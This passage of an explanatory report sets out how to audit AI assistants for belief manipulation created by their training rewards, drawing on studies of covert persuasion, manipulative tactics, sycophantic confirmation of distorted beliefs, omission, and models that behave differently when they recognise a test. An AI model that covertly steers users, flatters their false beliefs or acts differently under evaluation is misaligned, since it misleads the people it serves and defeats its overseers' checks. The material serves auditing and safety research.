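| Penalise unnatural change | How this user would have changed alone | Correcting mistakes the user would have kept |
| Score as if beliefs had stayed the same | What the user would do after a reply that left those beliefs alone | Correcting beliefs at all |
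| Freeze a user model | The same, or the incentive can return | Adapting to changes the user welcomes |
| Shorten the horizon | Nothing new | Teaching and other slow help |
| Let the user set the target | The target, and what carrying on was worth if the user stops | Raising what the user didn't think to ask about |
| Reward unaided performance | Results of a later test without the assistant | Help with the decision at hand |
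| Reward a range of options | What people can reach, and how they behave | Committing to one option |

The trader's question probably needs more than one of these objectives. A developer can write an answer key for whether three months of profits show skill. Rewarding truer beliefs fits that part best, because it directly rewards the assistant for correcting her, even if she would rather not hear it. On whether she would enjoy the life, every objective either requires a fact about her that nobody can observe or builds in somebody's view of what is good for her. A cautious developer could leave that part out of the reward and have people write and revise the coach's questions. The questions would improve more slowly, but training would not select them for their influence on her.

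## How such a system could be audited

Changing an objective doesn't guarantee that the trained assistant will behave as its developer hoped, so someone has to check the finished product. The children's science tutor, for example, gave away more key terms when its reward penalised doing so. An auditor could read the reward, run a trial to see which way users' beliefs move, count manipulative tactics, read real conversations and ask users what they noticed. Researchers have tried versions of these methods separately, mostly on assistants instructed to persuade. The methods measure influence, but they don't determine whether that influence meets a legal definition of manipulation.

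### Read the objective

The auditor starts by listing everything that shapes the assistant's behavior: each reward term and its weight, the proxy it uses, the person or model that produces the score, and the training data. The list should also include the metrics managers use to choose between finished versions. If managers keep the version that brings people back, they are selecting for return visits, even if no reward term measures them.

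The auditor then writes down the changes in belief that could raise the score, and looks for a term that charges for each. For the coach that questions the would-be day trader, the result might look like this:

| What to list | Entry for the coach |
|---|---|
| Reward term | Reflection |
| Proxy | How many personal considerations the user writes about |
| Scorer | A judge model that reads the transcript |
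| Training data | Conversations in which questions about hopes drew longer answers than questions about losses |
| Belief changes that could raise the score | Thinking she has a gift for trading, thinking her job is making her miserable, doubting a decision she had settled |
| Terms that charge for those changes | None |

Listing the belief changes takes some imagination, so the auditor should also test the judge model directly. One way is to write pairs of equally long and thoughtful transcripts, one where the user ends up with a true belief about her returns and one where she ends up with a false belief. If the judge model gives both the same score, the reward doesn't favor true beliefs over false ones.

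Another method is to test which replies the reward favours. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, did this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such models predict which replies people would prefer, and developers use their scores as a reward. The researchers generated 360 conversations in which an assistant might take over the user's judgement, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose took over the user's judgement about as often as the average reply did. The reward therefore neither encouraged the behaviour much nor prevented it, though the model that graded the replies was inconsistent. An auditor could similarly have the coach's judge model choose among 32 possible questions and count how often it picks one about losses.

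### Test which way beliefs move

A reward can contain an incentive that training never acted on, so the auditor also needs a trial. The auditor recruits people on both sides of a claim and randomly assigns them to use the assistant, read a static page or do nothing. Everyone rates the claim from 0 to 100 before and after. The result is the

excess belief shift = average of *s* × (final − starting) with the assistant − average of *s* × (final − starting) in the comparison group

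where *s* is +1 or −1 and sets which direction counts as positive. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, use a sign like this to mark the side their chatbot argued for. A reflection coach has no assigned side, so the auditor would do the calculation three times:

- To detect drift in one direction, *s* is +1 for everyone.
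- To detect hardening, *s* is +1 for people who start above 50 and −1 for people who start below it.
- To detect movement towards the evidence, *s* is +1 for claims the evidence supports and −1 for claims it contradicts.

Suppose the claim is that three profitable months are good evidence of skill, which is false. Believers start at 70 and doubters at 30. In the comparison group they end at 68 and 32, because some of the first ratings were high or low by chance and move back towards the middle when people answer again. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes this effect. The table gives three invented results for the assistant, assuming that *s* is +1 for everyone and that there are as many believers as doubters.

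| Pattern | Believers end at | Doubters end at | Believers' excess shift | Doubters' excess shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the evidence | 45 | 20 | −23 | −12 | −17.5 |
| Upward drift | 76 | 40 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Hardening | 76 | 24 | +8 | −8 | 0 |

The average does not show the hardening at all. The trial needs both true and false claims, because the upward drift would have looked like learning if the claim had been true.

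The meaning of the result depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who use the assistant with people who get nothing measures its whole effect, while comparing them with people who read a balanced page measures what conversation adds to the facts. Moore and colleagues had their control group chat with a chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, which controls for any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. To isolate the effect of the reward, the auditor needs a group that uses a version of the same model from before it was trained on the reward, which only the developer can supply.

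The trial can use people's real decisions. Moore and colleagues had 106 people each bring a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 argued against the option they leaned toward. They moved significantly further toward GPT-5's position than the control group did. For decisions like these, the auditor can test for drift and hardening, but usually can't test accuracy because there is no known correct answer.

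It also helps to look at individuals. Moore and colleagues asked people for a new rating after every message and found two groups. One group of 44 people moved by about 4 points on average, and the other, of 40 people, moved by about 44, mostly early on. Hardly anyone moved by close to the overall average of about 23 points. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* sorts people by whether they switched sides, became surer, became less sure, didn't change or moved against the AI. A surprising number moved against it, often because they had misread which side it was on. With a coach that takes no side, an auditor could still count how many people reversed, strengthened or weakened their starting view.

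### How many people the trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

where SD is the standard deviation. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. To detect a 2-point shift when the standard deviation is 25 points, the auditor needs

2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450

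people per group, or 7,350 for the assistant, the page and the group that does nothing. A 5-point shift needs only 392 per group.

Hardening can be as easy to detect as drift if the auditor tests for it. If believers rise by 2 points and doubters fall by 2, the gap between them grows by 4 points, and 2,450 people per group are again enough, with half from each side. If only the believers move, the gap grows by only 2 points, and the trial needs 9,800 people per group.

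### Count tactics and effects separately

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure manipulative tactics, which they call *propensity*, separately from changes in people's beliefs and actions, which they call *efficacy*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants considered a public policy, how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two fictitious health supplements to choose. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others chatted with Gemini, which had a covert instruction to argue for one side but not to deceive anyone or make up facts. A third group chatted with a version that also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The table shows the share of participants initially opposed to the assigned side who switched to it.

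| Subject | One-sided cards | Gemini with a covert aim | Gemini with a covert aim and manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, using a judge model to look for eight of them, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions, and in 8.8% from the version without them. Yet the two versions won over about the same share of people, and the difference could easily be chance. In the supplement experiments, the instructions did make a clear difference. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict how well it influences people.

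Appeals to fear or guilt may even backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that contained them, and more likely to be persuaded when the model maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, though, and a model might appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade.

Gemini also affected what people did with money. In the investment experiments, about 60% of those who chatted with either version put part of a bonus into the strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read cards.

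The cards were one-sided too, so these results show how much more a chat with Gemini persuades people than slanted text does, and they understate Gemini's influence compared with leaving people alone. The supplement cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may be part of why Gemini seemed weak on health. Results on one topic didn't predict results on another, and people in India differed significantly from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An auditor should therefore test a career coach on career decisions, in the countries where people use it.

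The count of tactics is less certain than the count of people who changed sides. The judge model correctly classified 95% of the examples that experts had labelled as clear, but it agreed with ordinary raters on only 57% of borderline cases. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the borderline cases agreed with the judge not much more often than chance, and with the ordinary raters no more often than chance.

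The eight tactics don't include omission, so counting them would miss the coach's silence about losses. To catch it, an auditor could ask experts to list what matters to the decision, then count how often the coach raises each item with users who lean towards resigning and with users who lean against it. If the coach asked 80% of users about their free mornings and only 5% about their worst month, the auditor would have found a slant.

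### Read real conversations

Logs from a deployed assistant show what users choose to talk about, whereas people in experiments talk about a subject the researchers chose and are usually paid to do so. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers studied summaries so that they didn't have to read users' messages.

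The researchers looked for distorted beliefs, replaced value judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. A transcript seldom reveals what the person valued or did next, so they refer to the risk of any of these as *disempowerment potential*. The models rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counts as severe.

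| What the classifiers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

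The severe cases amount to about one conversation in 1,300. That would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers assume for illustration. The figures in the second and third rows are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted may never return to the conversation to say so. The differences between subjects matter for a coaching app because an overall rate that includes programming help would make any general assistant look safer than its personal advice is.

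When Claude risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it was mostly by agreeing with what the user already thought, rarely by inventing facts. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. This would probably appear as hardening in a direction test.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential and in those where the user had visibly adopted a distorted belief. It was much lower in conversations where the user had acted against their own values, which they often regretted. Ratings may therefore help detect harm that users notice, but reward harm they miss. The comparison is rough, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

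In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people started leaving ratings. An auditor who had only the logs would be equally unable to tell what caused a shift after every update.

The classifiers make mistakes too. On 50 conversations that a person had also labelled, the main classifier matched the person's severity rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A cheaper model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. In a test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the main classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

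Rare problems are especially hard to count. Suppose 500 of a million conversations are severe, and a classifier finds 450 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Screening out most harmless conversations first reduces this problem, but 50 labelled examples are far too few to measure an error rate of one in a thousand.

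The classifiers also process each conversation separately, so they can't track a user who comes back every evening. And transcripts can make an assistant look better than it is. In the career agent's transcripts, users sounded more certain than surveys showed they were.

### Ask the users

An auditor can also ask people what they think the assistant was trying to achieve, but their unaided impressions may be unreliable. In Google DeepMind's investment experiments, people rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Both versions of Gemini scored 3.8 out of 5, although both had covert instructions to push one fund.

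*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge an assistant differently when software points out its tactics during the conversation. 488 people asked for advice from an assistant that had a harmful hidden aim, with or without an interface called DISARM. The interface highlights manipulative wording in a reply, names the tactic, and explains how it might work on the user and what hidden aim it could serve. It also interrupts the conversation once so that nobody misses the warning.

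People who saw these annotations moved 78% less towards the assistant's aim. They considered its advice more biased and harder to act on, and the assistant less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. By contrast, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference to what people chose in the e-book trial. Explaining how a tactic works may account for the difference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

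Smith and colleagues first interviewed 12 people about a prototype. One sensed that the assistant was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how," and said that the labels made it more apparent. Others ignored a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it was too much to read. The assistant was so blatant that people often didn't need the labels, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

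The experiment shows what people conclude when DISARM names possible hidden aims for them, not what they could work out alone. Everyone in it talked to a manipulative assistant, so it also can't show whether the annotations would put people off honest advice. An auditor would want another group to see the same kind of annotations while talking to an assistant with no hidden aim. If that group's trust fell just as far, the annotations would be making people suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad.

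An auditor could ask the reflection coach's users which conclusion it seemed to favour and which subjects it avoided, then tell them how the reward works and ask whether they still accept the way it influenced them. The auditor would question users instead of relying on an interface because the coach has no hidden aim that an interface could display.

### What the audit could miss

*Simulated users* are much cheaper than thousands of real ones, but they can mislead. Moore and colleagues had a judge model score how human the belief changes in a conversation looked, out of 100. Real people scored 80.0, a language model playing a person scored 64.7, and a simulator that explicitly tracked its beliefs scored 81.3. The judge was also a language model, so these scores are weak evidence that the belief-tracking simulator is realistic. But the choice of simulator changed which persuaders looked most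 effective, which is reason enough not to rely on a single simulator. In Google DeepMind's simulated policy conversations, 64.5% of replies contained manipulative tactics when the model had manipulative instructions, about twice the rate with real people. Auditors can use simulations to find problems to test on people, but not to estimate how common those problems are.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated such effects. A trial inside the ordinary product, with ordinary users, gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Reading the reward avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

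*Slow effects* are easy to miss in a single session. Suppose the coach makes people half a point more confident each week. Detecting that after one session would take 39,200 people per group. If the effect accumulates to 5 points over a ten-week trial, 392 per group are enough. But if a quarter of them drop out during the trial, the auditor has to start with about 520 per group, and should check whether the people who left were the ones the coach had upset.

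Personalisation can hide harm to a small group. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it. If an assistant moved 2% of its users by 20 points and didn't affect the rest, the average shift would be 0.4 points, and a trial would need about 61,000 people per arm to detect it. A trial with only those vulnerable users would need about 25 per arm, but the auditor would have to know whom to recruit. An auditor could look for such groups by creating pairs of test accounts that differ in a single detail, such as a recent divorce, and comparing the questions the assistant asks each. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, the accounts also need matching histories.

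### Who has access

Anyone with enough money can run a direction test on a public assistant or survey its users, but only the developer has the reward, the model as it was before training on that reward, and the full conversation logs.

European law gives outsiders some rights over the largest services. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026, ChatGPT is now a "very large online search engine" under that act. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks its service poses, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being.

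Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation also brings independent audits and access to data. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers can get only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is probably of little use for an audit like this one because people's conversations about quitting their jobs are private.

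It's not clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. That argument could determine whether the duties cover ChatGPT's study mode. They wouldn't apply to a small coaching app, because they cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

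OpenAI has also voluntarily given some outsiders access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would examine its safety work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's assignment is the closest to the audit described here. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether training gives them an incentive to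 do so. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Both projects examine models and the tests developers run on them, but neither tests what users come to believe.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

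A smaller developer, such as the coach's maker, could make an outside audit possible without letting anyone into its offices. It could publish its reward terms and let researchers use the model from before the reward training. A university could then recruit 2,450 people to use each version, before and after that training, and measure what the reward changed.
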